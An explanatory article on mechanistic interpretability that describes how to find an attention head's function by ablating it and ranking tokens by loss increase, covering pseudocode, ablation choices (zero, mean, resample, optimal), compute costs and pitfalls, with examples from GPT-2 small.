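# Finding out what an attention head does from the tokens whose loss rises most when it is removed

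## What is an attention head, and why look for the tokens where it matters?

An attention head is a small unit inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. It reads information from earlier positions in a text and writes it to the position the model is currently processing. Models have hundreds or thousands of heads, and nobody assigns a head its job. Training adjusts all the weights together so that the model predicts text better, and researchers have to find out afterwards what each part does. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that attempts this by reverse-engineering the computations of trained networks.

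One way to find out what an attention head does is to remove it and see which of the model's predictions get worse. Researchers first run the model over a large body of text and record how well it predicts each token. They then run it over the same text with the head ablated, which means replacing the head's output with something uninformative, such as zeros or its average output. Finally, they sort the tokens by how much worse the prediction became and look for what the top ones have in common. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, this method led researchers to describe one head as doing "copy suppression", which means lowering the score of a word that the model was about to repeat from earlier in the text.

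### What one head computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position it produces a raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. The per-token loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A token with probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and a token with probability 0.05 has a loss of 3.00 nats.

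The residual stream connects a transformer's input tokens to its output logits. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. The stream has one vector per position, which starts as the token's embedding (the vector that represents the token), and every layer adds its output to that vector. An attention layer consists of several heads working in parallel, each of which adds its own vector. In most models, attention layers alternate with MLP layers, which process each position separately, so only the heads carry information from one position to another.

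At every position $j$, a head computes a value vector $v_j = W_V x_j$ from the residual stream $x_j$. For each position $i$, it then takes a weighted average of these vectors, $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, where the attention weight $A_{ij}$ is the share of position $i$'s attention that goes to position $j$. The weights at each position add up to one and cover only that position and earlier ones. The head multiplies the average by an output matrix, $h_i = W_O r_i$, and adds the result to the residual stream at position $i$. It calculates the attention weights separately, by forming a query $W_Q x_i$ at the current position and a key $W_K x_j$ at each position it could attend to, then applying a softmax to the dot products of the query with the keys.

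A head therefore has two parts that researchers can study separately. The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ form the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ form the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes from there. Because of this split, even a useful head will make some predictions worse, as Elhage's group observed in one-layer models. Suppose a head uses an earlier "keep" to make "mind" more likely after "in", and "bay" more likely after "at". The OV circuit's output depends on "keep" but not on "in" or "at", so the head must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

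The best-understood type is the induction head. Take the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". At the second "cat", an induction head attends to "sat", the token that followed the first "cat", and raises its logit. In the simplest version, this takes two heads in different layers. The earlier one, a previous-token head, writes at each position which token came just before, so the position of "sat" records that "cat" preceded it. The induction head's QK circuit matches the second "cat" to that record, which makes the head attend to "sat", and its OV circuit copies "sat" into the prediction. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help.

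If someone ablates this head, the loss on the second "sat" should rise, and the loss on the first should hardly move. The loss difference measures this change. It is the per-token loss in the ablated run minus the per-token loss in the clean run. If the probability of the second "sat" falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the loss difference is 2.30 nats. This number includes all of the head's effects on the prediction. Some of the effect is direct, because the model computes its logits from the residual stream, and the head's vector is part of that sum. The rest passes through later heads and layers, which take the head's output as part of their input.

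### Strongest examples, for a neuron and for a head

There is a simpler way to study a single neuron. Its activation on a given token is one number, so a researcher can run a large dataset through the model, sort the tokens by that number and read the top of the list. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) describes this practice of deducing a neuron's function from the examples that activate it most. Interventions sometimes support the deduced function. In one image generator, switching a "tree" neuron on added a tree to the picture, and switching it off removed one.

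A head gives no single number to sort by. At each position it produces a whole row of attention weights and an output vector, and neither has an obvious order from weak to strong. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda made this an open problem in a list of 200 that he published around the turn of 2022 to 2023 (ML & AI Safety Updates (2023), a newsletter, announced it in the first week of January). Problem 6.28 on the list is to find a good equivalent, for attention heads, of a neuron's maximally activating examples. Nanda suggested several things one might maximise:

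- the length of the vector that the head adds to the residual stream
- the entropy of the attention pattern, meaning how widely the head spreads its attention
- the largest attention weight on any token other than the first
- the length of the value vectors, weighted by attention
- the attention or its entropy, after weighting by the length of the value vectors

These measures would pick out different text. Elhage and colleagues observed that an induction head that finds no earlier copy of the current token attends to the first token of the text and does nothing. This is the reason for excluding the first token. Entropy seems a poor fit for such a head, because its attention is concentrated both when it is active and when it does nothing. The length of the output is more promising, but a long vector can point in a direction that has little effect on the next-token prediction. Nanda proposed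 testing any candidate measure first on induction heads, where the right answer is known.

There is also a more general reason to doubt measures based on attention. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews experiments from 2019 in which researchers drastically changed attention patterns without changing the model's predictions, and others in which removing heavily attended tokens often had little effect. A head may therefore attend sharply on a text where it makes no difference.

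Two other problems on Nanda's list approach heads through their effects. In problem 1.12, about small attention-only models with three or four layers, he proposed ablating a single head, running the model on a lot of text and measuring the change in performance, to find the most important heads and see whether any of them were not induction heads. In problem 6.50, he suggested running two different models on a lot of text and looking at the biggest per-token differences in log probability. He left open whether log probability was the best quantity to compare, and listed plain probability, the logit and log probability with a floor at −5 as alternatives. The floor would stop tokens that one model gets badly wrong from dominating the list.

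The method described here combines the two. It treats the model with one head ablated as a second model, and the loss difference is the difference between the two models' log probabilities for the token that actually came next. This gives each head one number per token, which neurons already had and heads lacked. A neuron's activation measures how strongly the neuron responded, whereas a loss difference measures how much the prediction depended on the head. A head can write a large vector on a token that the model would have predicted just as well without it, and that token will not appear near the top of the list.

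### Average importance and per-token importance

Researchers were ablating heads before 2022. Two well-known studies from 2019 did this, or something close to it, but the researchers wanted to find out how many heads a model needs.

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, replaced the output of one head at a time with zeros in an English-to-French translation model. They scored each altered model by BLEU, which measures how far a translation overlaps with a human reference. The intact model scored 36.05. Of the 96 self-attention heads in the encoder (the half of the model that reads the source sentence), only 8 changed the score significantly when removed, and 4 of those 8 raised it. The largest drop from removing any one of the 96 was 0.53 points. They also tested BERT, a model for classifying and analysing text, by its accuracy on a language-inference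 task, and found that most heads could be removed individually with little change.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, attached a gate to each encoder head of a translation model and trained the model further, with a penalty for every gate that stayed open. On an English–Russian dataset, this closed 38 of the 48 gates and lowered the BLEU score by 0.15. On film subtitles, keeping only 4 heads lowered it by no more than 0.25. The last heads to be pruned were the specialised ones, which attend to a neighbouring word or to a word in a particular grammatical relation, such as a verb's object. (Kadem and Zheng's review says Voita's group found the neighbouring-word heads among the least important, which is the reverse of what the group reported.) Voita's group identified these specialities from the attention patterns rather than from the pruning, for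 instance by counting how often a head's largest weight fell on the adjacent word. Because the encoder kept training while the gates closed, the surviving heads could take over work from the others, so the result shows how few heads a model can manage with after it has adjusted.

Later papers also describe many heads as dispensable in this sense. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) reports that, in a simplified mathematical model of attention with suitable variants of the softmax, heads can be removed until about one remains for each hidden feature in the data. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) interprets the 2019 results as a sign of redundancy and adds that a head's effect can depend on context.

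The average change in loss can hide what a head does. Suppose a head lowers the loss by 2 nats on one token in a thousand and does nothing anywhere else. Ablating it raises the average loss by only 0.002 nats, which is easy to dismiss. A second head that lowers the loss by 0.002 nats on every token has the same average effect, but presumably does a very different job. A third might lower the loss by 1 nat on one token in a hundred and raise it by 1 nat on another one in a hundred, so its average effect is zero. Sorting the tokens by loss difference distinguishes the three heads.

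BLEU and accuracy hide even more, because a head can change a word's probability a lot without changing which word or label the model outputs. Michel and colleagues built a faster importance score from how sensitive the loss is to each head, and found it crucial to take the absolute value on each example before averaging so that large positive and negative contributions would not cancel. This solves the problem for the third head in the example above, but not for the first, whose rare large effect is still lost in the average. Averages are useful for finding heads that matter broadly, since the heads whose removal mattered most on one of Michel's test sets tended to matter most on a second, from a different domain.

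In 2022, Olsson and colleagues showed how much more one can learn from the loss on each token than from the average loss. They compared a model's per-token losses on the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book before and after the short period early in training when induction heads form. Most of the changes were in repeated text. The model became much better at finishing "Dursleys" once the name had already appeared, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because every earlier "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley".

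The same researchers ran more than 50,000 ablations of single heads, across small models and many stages of training, and recorded the loss on each token every time. In the published analysis, they condensed each ablation into summary numbers, one of which measures how closely removing the head resembles undoing the change from that early period. The resemblance was strong for induction heads, as expected. But in a six-layer attention-only model, removing one head that was not an induction head had a similar effect, and they listed it among their unexplained curiosities with the question "What is this head?" They could tell from the summary number that the head was important, but they would have to look at the tokens to find out what it did.

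## How is the analysis carried out, step by step?

The researcher runs the model twice on the same text, with and without the head, subtracts the first run's loss on each token from the second's, and reads many of the tokens whose loss rose most. The text should resemble the model's training data, since training on that data gave the head its function. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) ran GPT-2 small on OpenWebText, an open-source replication of its training data. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) studied a head in Pythia-1.4B on passages from The Pile, the model's training data.

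This pseudocode covers one head:

```
def token_losses(logits, tokens):
    logp = log_softmax(logits)              # over the vocabulary
    return [-logp[t][tokens[t+1]] for t in 0 .. n-2]

def ablate(r):                              # r: position x head x head width
    r[:, head, :] = replacement             # one head, every position
    return r

records = []
for text_id, tokens in corpus:              # n tokens in each text
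    clean   = token_losses(model(tokens), tokens)
    ablated = token_losses(model(tokens, edit r in `layer` with ablate), tokens)
    for t in first_position .. n-2:
        records.append((ablated[t] - clean[t], text_id, t))

sort records by loss difference, largest first
for (difference, text_id, t) in records chosen for reading:
    print the text around token t+1
    print the tokens to which the head attends most from position t
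    print the tokens whose log-probability the head raised or lowered most
```

After that, someone sorts the printed examples into groups, writes a description of what the head seems to do, and counts how many of the tokens fit the description.

The model predicts token t+1 from position t, so the loss on a token corresponds to the head's attention from the position before it. An easy mistake is to display the attention from the token itself, which shows how the head helped to predict the next token.

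The program saves only the loss difference and its location. Saving the logits too would take about 100 gigabytes for a million tokens, since GPT-2 small produces 50,257 logits at every position and each takes two bytes. Running the model again on the few hundred passages that someone will read takes much less storage.

### Where to replace the head's output

The variable `r` in the pseudocode is the weighted average of value vectors that each head computes before its output matrix. In practice, a layer places the averages of all its heads end to end in one long vector and multiplies that by one large matrix $W_O$, called the output projection. If $W_O^h$ is the block of the matrix that belongs to head $h$, the layer's output at position $i$ is

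$$W_O\,[r_i^1; \dots; r_i^H] = \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^h\, r_i^h .$$

*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (Kadir, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) derives its ablation from this sum. Setting $r^h$ to zero removes one term and leaves the others unchanged. The zeroing therefore has to happen after the head takes its average and before the projection.

The head's output has to be zeroed before the output projection, because the projection mixes the heads together. In an invented example, two heads produce the numbers 3 and 1, and the projection returns their sum and their difference, so the layer's output is (4, 2). Zeroing the first head before the projection gives (1, −1). Zeroing the first number of the layer's output instead gives (0, 2), which deletes only half of what each head contributed.

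This mistake is easy to make in GPT-2 small because each layer has 12 heads with 64 numbers each, and the total, 768, is also the length of the layer's output. A programmer can zero the first 64 numbers of the output, see no error message, and believe the first head is gone. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) reports that in one test on GPT-2 small, the effects measured this way had almost no correlation with the correct ones (0.057).

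Researchers disagree about whether a head's "output" means $r^h$ or $W_O^h r^h$. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) prefers the first, because the layer adds the heads' contributions before they reach the residual stream, and two contributions can cancel in that sum. The choice makes no difference for ablation, since replacing one vector also replaces the other. But if two heads write opposite vectors, removing either one leaves the other uncancelled, and the loss may rise even though the pair contributed nothing together.

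Zeroing the head's value vectors is another correct method in GPT-2, because a weighted average of zeros is zero. The example code in TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, a guide to a library for inspecting and editing a model's activations, does this to a head in the first layer. The average loss on one sentence rises from 3.999 to 4.117. (The accompanying text describes removing head 7, but the code removes head 8, so it is worth checking the index.)

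The shortcut of zeroing a head's values fails in many newer models, where several heads share one set of keys and values. *Periodic Weak Spots* (2026) gives the example of a layer with 16 heads and four shared sets, where zeroing one set of values would remove four heads. Each head still has its own attention weights and therefore its own weighted average of the values, so editing that average just before the output projection removes only that head.

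### Every position, and the layers above

The pseudocode ablates the head at every position, even those far from the token whose loss is being studied. Kadir's group did the same, because what a head writes at an earlier position can affect the prediction through a later layer. In the "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" example, the induction head uses information that the previous-token head wrote at the first "sat". Ablating the previous-token head only at the second "cat" would not remove that information.

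The analyst also chooses whether to let later heads change their attention patterns when a head is removed. In the pseudocode, later heads recompute their attention from the altered residual stream. Olsson and colleagues published results from a different version, which they call pattern-preserving ablation. They ran the model once to record all the attention weights, then ran it again with one head zeroed and every head forced to use the recorded weights. Later heads still attend to the same positions, and only the content at those positions changes.

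*Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) reports similar results from both versions of the ablation, but this may not hold for every head. A previous-token head is useful largely because its output determines where the induction head attends. Fixing the attention weights preserves that effect, so the ablation would miss much of what the head does. For a head whose function is unknown, the ordinary version seems safer to start with.

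Software errors can also spoil the clean run. Libraries usually remove the head with a hook, a function that intercepts an activation while the model runs. In TransformerLens, hooks stay attached until something removes them, so a program that crashes halfway can leave one behind, and the next "clean" run will be missing a head. Repeating the clean run at the end and comparing its losses with those from the first run catches this. Hook names can also cause errors because they differ between the library's old and new systems, as TransformerLens' *The Hook System* documents.

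### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the corpus has 1,000 tokens and removing a head changes the prediction of only four. All of these numbers are invented.

| Correct token | Probability in the clean run | Probability in the ablated run | Loss difference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.693 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.057 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.33 | −0.095 |

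The loss difference equals $\ln(p_{\text{clean}}/p_{\text{ablated}})$, so it depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. Removing the head lowers token A's probability by 25 percentage points and token B's by one, but both probabilities halve, so the two tokens tie for the largest loss difference, ln 2. Token C's probability falls by five points, but its loss difference is far smaller than B's. Token D has a negative loss difference because the model gives it a higher probability without the head.

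The four differences add up to 1.35 nats, or 0.00135 nats per token over the whole corpus. McDougall and colleagues measured an average loss of 3.047 for GPT-2 small on OpenWebText, and an increase of 0.00135 would raise it to 3.048.

### Reading and counting

The correct token alone often doesn't show what the head does, so the program should also print the tokens that the head made more or less likely, whether or not they were correct. One of McDougall's examples is "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess passwords". The model would otherwise tend to repeat "Adobe" where "passwords" belongs, and the head helps by making "Adobe" less likely.

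To see how removing the head affects each token in the vocabulary, the program subtracts the log-probabilities at position t in the ablated run from those in the clean run. If it uses raw logits instead, it first subtracts the average logit in each run, because adding the same constant to every logit would look like an effect on every token even though it leaves the probabilities unchanged. Olsson's group also subtracted the average when they measured which tokens a head copies.

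The highest-ranked tokens can be atypical, so it helps to also read a random sample from a wider band. McDougall's group sampled from the 5% of tokens where the head helped most. Once a pattern emerges, the researcher has to turn it into a rule that a program can check, or the count will depend on how strictly they judge each example. For instance, Gould's group counted an example as copying if the correct token had already occurred in the text and was among the five tokens to which the head attended most. Such rules are crude; this one doesn't check whether the head raised the correct token's logit.

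A report can give either the share of tokens that fit the description or their share of the total loss difference, and the two can differ quite a lot. If 60 of 100 tokens fit but the other 40 have loss differences twice as large, the description covers 60% of the tokens and only 43% of the total loss difference. Gould and colleagues reported shares of the loss when they ranked tokens by loss, which seems the better choice if the aim is to account for how the head helps the model.

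The count should also be compared with a background rate, which comes from applying the same rule to randomly chosen tokens. Many words in ordinary text are repeats, so a rule that requires only a repeated word will fit many tokens that have nothing to do with the head. It is also better to do the counting in passages that the reader did not use when writing the description.

### Choosing and cutting the text

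The analysis needs more text when the head matters on fewer tokens. Gould's group used 128 passages of 512 tokens, or about 65,000 tokens. Olsson's group used 10,000 passages of the same length, or about 5.1 million tokens. A head that matters on one token in 10,000 would have six or seven useful examples in the smaller sample and around 500 in the larger one.

The length of each passage limits which of a head's functions the analysis can detect. If the program cuts the text into pieces of 128 tokens, a head that retrieves a name from 300 tokens back will appear to do nothing. The amount of preceding text also affects how well the model predicts overall. After the early part of training, Olsson's models predicted the 500th token of a passage better than the 50th by roughly 0.4 nats. Longer passages are therefore usually better, up to the model's maximum input length, which is 1,024 tokens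 for GPT-2 small.

The first few positions are a poor place to look for what a head does, because there is hardly any earlier text to read from. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) reviews earlier findings about "attention sinks", uninformative positions, usually the first, that still receive a large share of attention. The first token will therefore often top a list of the most-attended tokens. McDougall's group skipped the marker that opens the text when they picked the two most-attended tokens in each example.

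It is still a good idea to put that marker in front of every passage. Olsson's group accidentally left it out of one test and found that some heads that matched repeated text in real documents got unusually low scores without it. The program can keep the marker in the input and leave the first few positions out of the ranking.

Web text contains many copies of the same licence, menu or press release. If removing the head sharply raises the loss on a word in one of these, every copy of that word will rank near the top. A reader could then mistake 30 copies of one sentence for 30 independent pieces of evidence. Removing near-duplicates and allowing only one or two examples per document prevents this.

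Repetition within a passage has a larger effect, because the model can predict the second copy from the first. In a test in the TransformerLens notebook, GPT-2 small reads 50 random tokens and then the same 50 again, and its predictions go from terrible to very good at the halfway point. If a web page prints its menu twice, an induction head can therefore score highly on nearly every word of the second copy. Predicting repeated text is part of the head's job, but a reader who sees only such examples may miss what the head does in ordinary prose.

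One sentence of context is often too little to show. One example from Gould's group ends with the start of a citation, "[@B", and the correct next token is "3". To understand why, a reader needs to see the previous citation, "[@B2]", a full sentence earlier. A workable display might show about 50 tokens before the target, plus a short excerpt around each of the most-attended tokens, however far back they are. A few tokens after the target are also useful, because a token can be a fragment such as "keley" from "Berkeley". The display should clearly mark these later tokens as text that was not in the model's input when it predicted the target.

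### What it costs

Analyzing one head takes two passes over the corpus, one with the full model and one with the head ablated. The full model's losses can be reused for every head, so each further head adds only one pass. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so analyzing every head takes 144 ablated passes and one clean pass. A forward pass takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter per token. With 124 million parameters and a million tokens, all 145 passes take about 3.6 × 10¹⁶ operations, or 12 minutes on a GPU that sustains 50 trillion operations per second.

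Caching reduces the computation somewhat. Removing a head in layer 8 changes nothing in layers 1 to 7, so the program can store the residual stream from the clean run and start the ablated run at layer 8. In GPT-2 small, an ablated run still has to go through 6.5 of the 12 layers on average. The total saving is about a third, because every ablated run also needs the final step that turns the residual stream into 50,257 logits, and that step takes as much compute as five or six layers.

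The cache takes up about 18 gigabytes per million tokens if the program stores the input to every layer at two bytes per number. The simplest solution is to go through the corpus in small batches. For each batch, the program does the clean run, then all 144 ablations, and discards the cache. The loss differences take up much less space because there is only one number per token for each head.

The analysis is harder on larger models because they have more heads and each pass takes more compute. Olsson and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to ablate every head grows with the number of parameters to the power 1.33, so a model ten times larger needs about 21 times as much. They ablated heads only in their small models. Kadir and colleagues tested every head in models with up to 1,152 of them, but on a few hundred short prompts about one task.

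For a large model, one could test every head on a small sample of text, then use the full corpus only for the interesting ones. The average loss difference over each head's top 0.1% of tokens would be a better score for choosing them than the average over all tokens, although a small sample will still miss some heads whose function is rarely needed.

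## What should take the place of the removed head?

Leaving a head out of its layer's sum amounts to replacing its output with zeros. That sounds neutral, but it can do damage that has nothing to do with the head's job, so researchers often put something else in its place. As before, $r_i(x)$ is the head's weighted average of value vectors at position $i$, now of a text $x$, and $\tilde r_i$ is the replacement. There are four common kinds:

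| Ablation | Replacement | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $\tilde r_i = 0$ | How well does the model predict if the head adds nothing at all? |
| Mean | $\tilde r_i = \mathbb{E}_{x'}[r_i(x')]$ | How much does it matter that the head's output varies with the text? |
| Resample | $\tilde r_i = r_i(x')$, where $x'$ is another text chosen at random | What happens if the head's output belongs to a different text? |
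| Optimal | $\tilde r_i = a^*$, the constant that does the least damage on average | How well could the rest of the model do with no information from the head? |

Li and Janson proposed the most recent option, optimal ablation, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024). In earlier work on heads, Olsson and colleagues replaced a head's output with zeros, while McDougall and colleagues and Gould's group used means, so their loss differences aren't directly comparable.

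### What zero ablation removes

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into two parts:

$$r_i(x) = \mu_i + \delta_i(x)$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the head's average output and $\delta_i(x)$ is the deviation from it on a particular text. Only the deviation carries information about the text. Zero ablation removes both parts, and mean ablation removes only the deviation.

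The constant part matters because the rest of the model trained alongside a head that always added it. Later layers may depend on it as they depend on their own bias terms, the fixed numbers a layer adds regardless of its input. Olsson and colleagues point out that removing a head can shift the input to an MLP layer and "break" some of its neurons, even if the head had no meaningful role. Huang similarly worries that some of the effect measured in his zero ablations could come from putting the model in an unfamiliar state, since an output of exactly zero never occurred in training.

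Suppose a head raises the logit of "the" by 0.3 at every position in every text. Where "the" is the correct token and has a probability of 10%, zero ablation lowers the probability to about 7.6%, which raises the loss by 0.27 nats. If the head does little else, "the" will fill the top of the list of tokens whose loss rises most, and a reader may wrongly conclude that the head detects where an article belongs. Mean ablation leaves the constant boost in place, so these loss increases disappear.

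Mean ablation can also put the model in an unfamiliar state. If a head writes +5 in some direction on half of all texts and −5 on the other half, its mean is 0, a value it never writes. Li and Janson argue that almost any replacement creates a combination of activations that never occurred in training, because the other components still reflect the original text. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push a model's internal representations away from their natural distribution.

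It is therefore a matter of degree, and the average squared distance between the real output and its replacement gives a rough measure:

- zero ablation: $\lVert\mu_i\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert\delta_i\rVert^2$
- mean ablation: $\mathbb{E}\lVert\delta_i\rVert^2$
- resample ablation: $2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\delta_i\rVert^2$

By this measure, the mean is never further from the real output than zero is, and it is always closer than a random resample unless the head's output is constant. Zero is the furthest of the three when the head's mean output is larger than its typical deviation from that mean. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites a finding that estimates from replaced activations include interaction effects, which grow with the distance between the original and the replacement. Distance isn't the only thing that matters, though, since a small change in a sensitive direction can do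 more harm than a large one elsewhere.

### Which mean to take

It is better to compute the head's mean output once, on a large separate sample of texts, and use it throughout than to average over each batch the program processes. The batch average is the easiest mean to compute, but it works poorly when batches are small. If the program averages over eight texts at each position, one eighth of the replacement is the head's original output on the text being tested, so the ablation leaves some of the information in. The other seven texts add noise, and a token's loss difference will depend on which texts shared its batch.

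The sample used to compute the head's mean output should resemble the text under study, because the mean keeps whatever the head does throughout the sample. If the sample contains only Python code, the mean includes any output from the head that marks the text as code. Mean ablation with that sample can't show that the head detects code, whereas a mean over general web text could.

The mean can be taken over all positions together or separately at each position. Separate means preserve any part of the head's output that depends only on position in the text. A single mean removes this part too, so passing on positional information counts as part of what the head does. Separate means need enough text at every position. Li and Janson used 20,000 prompts of varying length, but only the longest reached the last position, so the mean there would have been that prompt's own output. They therefore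 used a single mean for all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

When Li and Janson zeroed a head or optimized a constant to replace its output, they left its output at the first position unchanged. Every text in their experiments began with the same marker, so the output there was always the same and carried no information. For an analysis of web text, a single mean over the later positions seems a reasonable default. When Li and Janson needed a single starting value for all positions, they left the first ten out of the average because early positions can have unusual effects.

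### Why resampling makes single tokens noisy

Resampling always replaces the head's output with something the head really writes, but that output comes from a different text. Li and Janson illustrate the problem with a model that has two possible inputs, each with its own correct label, and relies on one component to tell them apart. If the component's information disappears, the model should give each label a probability of 50%, for a loss of 0.69 nats. If the component instead has its value from the other input, the model is certain of the wrong label and the loss is infinite. They call the first case "deletion" and the second "spoofing".

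Resampling produces large loss increases on tokens where the inserted output happened to push hard towards a wrong answer, and these aren't necessarily the tokens where the head's real output helped most. This effect, called spoofing, should be worse when the inserted output comes from a text that has little in common with the original. Li and Janson found relatively low losses from resampling on a task where every prompt followed the same template, and relatively high losses on one where the sentence structure varied. Web text follows no template, so spoofing may be worse there.

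The randomness strongly affects a ranking of tokens, though it hardly changes an average over a corpus. Suppose a head makes no real difference on almost all of a million tokens, but the random replacement shifts each token's loss by an amount with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats. The average shift will be within a few ten-thousandths of a nat of its true value. But if the shifts follow a normal distribution, about 100 tokens will have loss differences above 0.37 nats by chance. A token on which the head lowers the loss by 0.3 nats would usually rank below them.

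Averaging each token's loss over several replacement texts reduces the noise. With 16 texts, the standard deviation falls to 0.025 nats and the same 100 places start at about 0.09 nats, but this takes 16 ablated runs instead of one. The result still won't exactly match mean ablation, because the loss is a convex function of the logits. If the head only adds to the logits and layer normalisation (which rescales the residual stream) stays fixed, the average loss over random replacements is at least as high as the loss with their mean.

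### The constant that does the least damage

Optimal ablation aims to measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible. Li and Janson define the replacement as

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M(x)\,\Vert\,M_a(x)\big)$$

where $M(x)$ is the full model's prediction and $M_a(x)$ is its prediction when the component's output is $a$. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero when they are identical.

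None of the four replacements carries any information about the current text, so if one does more damage than another, the extra damage must come from what it adds. Li and Janson therefore measure a component's importance by the damage done when it is replaced with the least damaging constant. A random replacement can't do less damage on average, because its average is taken over individual values, none of which does less damage than the best constant.

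There is no formula for $a^*$, so a program has to search for it. Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, does the same until the result on held-out data stops improving, for at most 1,000 steps. For a head in GPT-2 small, the search covers only 64 numbers, because Li and Janson replace the output before the projection. This also limits the constant to directions in the residual stream that the head can write to.

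They compared the methods on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right answer is "John". They ablated each of the 144 heads and 12 MLP layers separately and measured the average KL divergence from the full model's predictions:

| | Zero | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average divergence over the 156 components | 0.0584 | 0.0405 | 0.0559 | 0.0035 |
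| Optimal ablation's divergence as a share of this method's (median component) | 11.1% | 33.0% | 17.7% | 100% |
| Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | 0.590 | 0.825 | 0.828 | 0.907 |

So for the median component, about two thirds of the effect under mean ablation and almost nine tenths under zero ablation was avoidable. The low numbers for optimal ablation aren't evidence on their own, because the method picks the constant that makes them low. The last row gives more independent evidence. Counterfactual ablation replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names, so most of the inserted information still fits. Optimal ablation's ranking of the components was the most similar to counterfactual ablation's, and zero ablation's was the least similar. Counterfactual ablation is hard to use on ordinary text, because there is usually no matching sentence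 that differs only in the relevant words.

Ranking tokens depends on the loss at each one, but optimal ablation's guarantee covers only the average over the data. On any particular token, the optimal constant may do more damage than zero or the mean. Li and Janson also warn that some spoofing can remain, because if a head always writes something specific, there may be no value that later layers treat as "no information".

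Someone ranking tokens by loss difference could also choose the constant that minimises the loss on the correct tokens, as *MIB* does. Li and Janson prefer to match the full model's predictions, partly because each position then supplies a whole distribution instead of one observed token, so less data is needed. A constant trained on the correct tokens could also make the ablated model better than the original on the chosen data, which would make the head look harmful there.

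### When zero and mean disagree

Sometimes the choice makes little difference. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The score fell by 40.6% with zeros and by 36.3% with means. The standard deviations across four samples of problems were about 6 or 7, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) compared zero, mean and resample ablation in language and vision models and found that the results varied with the model and the setting.

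In May 2026, a researcher working in their spare time posted an experiment on a forum in which the two methods gave opposite answers. The researcher had trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks up a model's activations into more interpretable "features", on layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2-2B. One feature responded to repeated text, and the researcher wanted to know which head drove it. They ablated heads in that layer one at a time on 2,000 artificial sequences that each contained a repeated token:

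| Head in layer 12 | Change in the feature with zero ablation | Change with mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Replacing a head's output with zeros makes head 3 look like the clear driver of the feature, but replacing it with the head's mean output doesn't lower the feature for any head. A different feature fell by about 30% when the researcher ablated head 6 with either method.

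The experiment measured a feature's activation rather than the loss, so it doesn't show that the tokens with the highest loss differences would change as much. It also covered one layer of one model. It doesn't prove that zero ablation gave the wrong answer either, because the mean came from the same 2,000 sequences, all of which contained a repetition. If head 3 writes much the same signal on all of them, the mean would preserve at least part of that signal, which could keep the feature active. Using a mean over ordinary text would help to separate this explanation from damage caused by the zeros.

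*Thinking Sparks!* chose zero ablation after mean ablation failed to separate two groups of heads in a pilot. Mean-ablating five "reasoning" heads lowered the score on a set of competition maths problems from about 60 to about 50, and so did mean-ablating five heads from a comparison group. The paper's explanation is that a suitable mean is hard to find for open-ended problems that vary in length and content. That may be right, but it is a weak reason to prefer zeros, because the groups could also have differed mainly in their constant outputs. Zero ablation would then separate them without showing that one group does more with the text.

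### Which of the head's effects to count

A head affects a prediction both directly and through later components, and the analyst can let the replacement act on all of these routes or only some:

| | Attention weights of later heads | Values of later heads, and later MLP layers | Head's own contribution to the logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effect | recomputed | recomputed | replaced |
| Pattern-preserving ablation | as in the clean run | recomputed | replaced |
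| Direct effect only | as in the clean run | as in the clean run | replaced |

The direct effect takes the least compute because the program doesn't need to run the layers again. It takes the final residual stream from the clean run, subtracts the vector the head wrote there, adds the replacement and converts the result to logits. The direct effect includes only what the head wrote at the position where the model makes the prediction, since the head's output at earlier positions can reach that position only through later heads.

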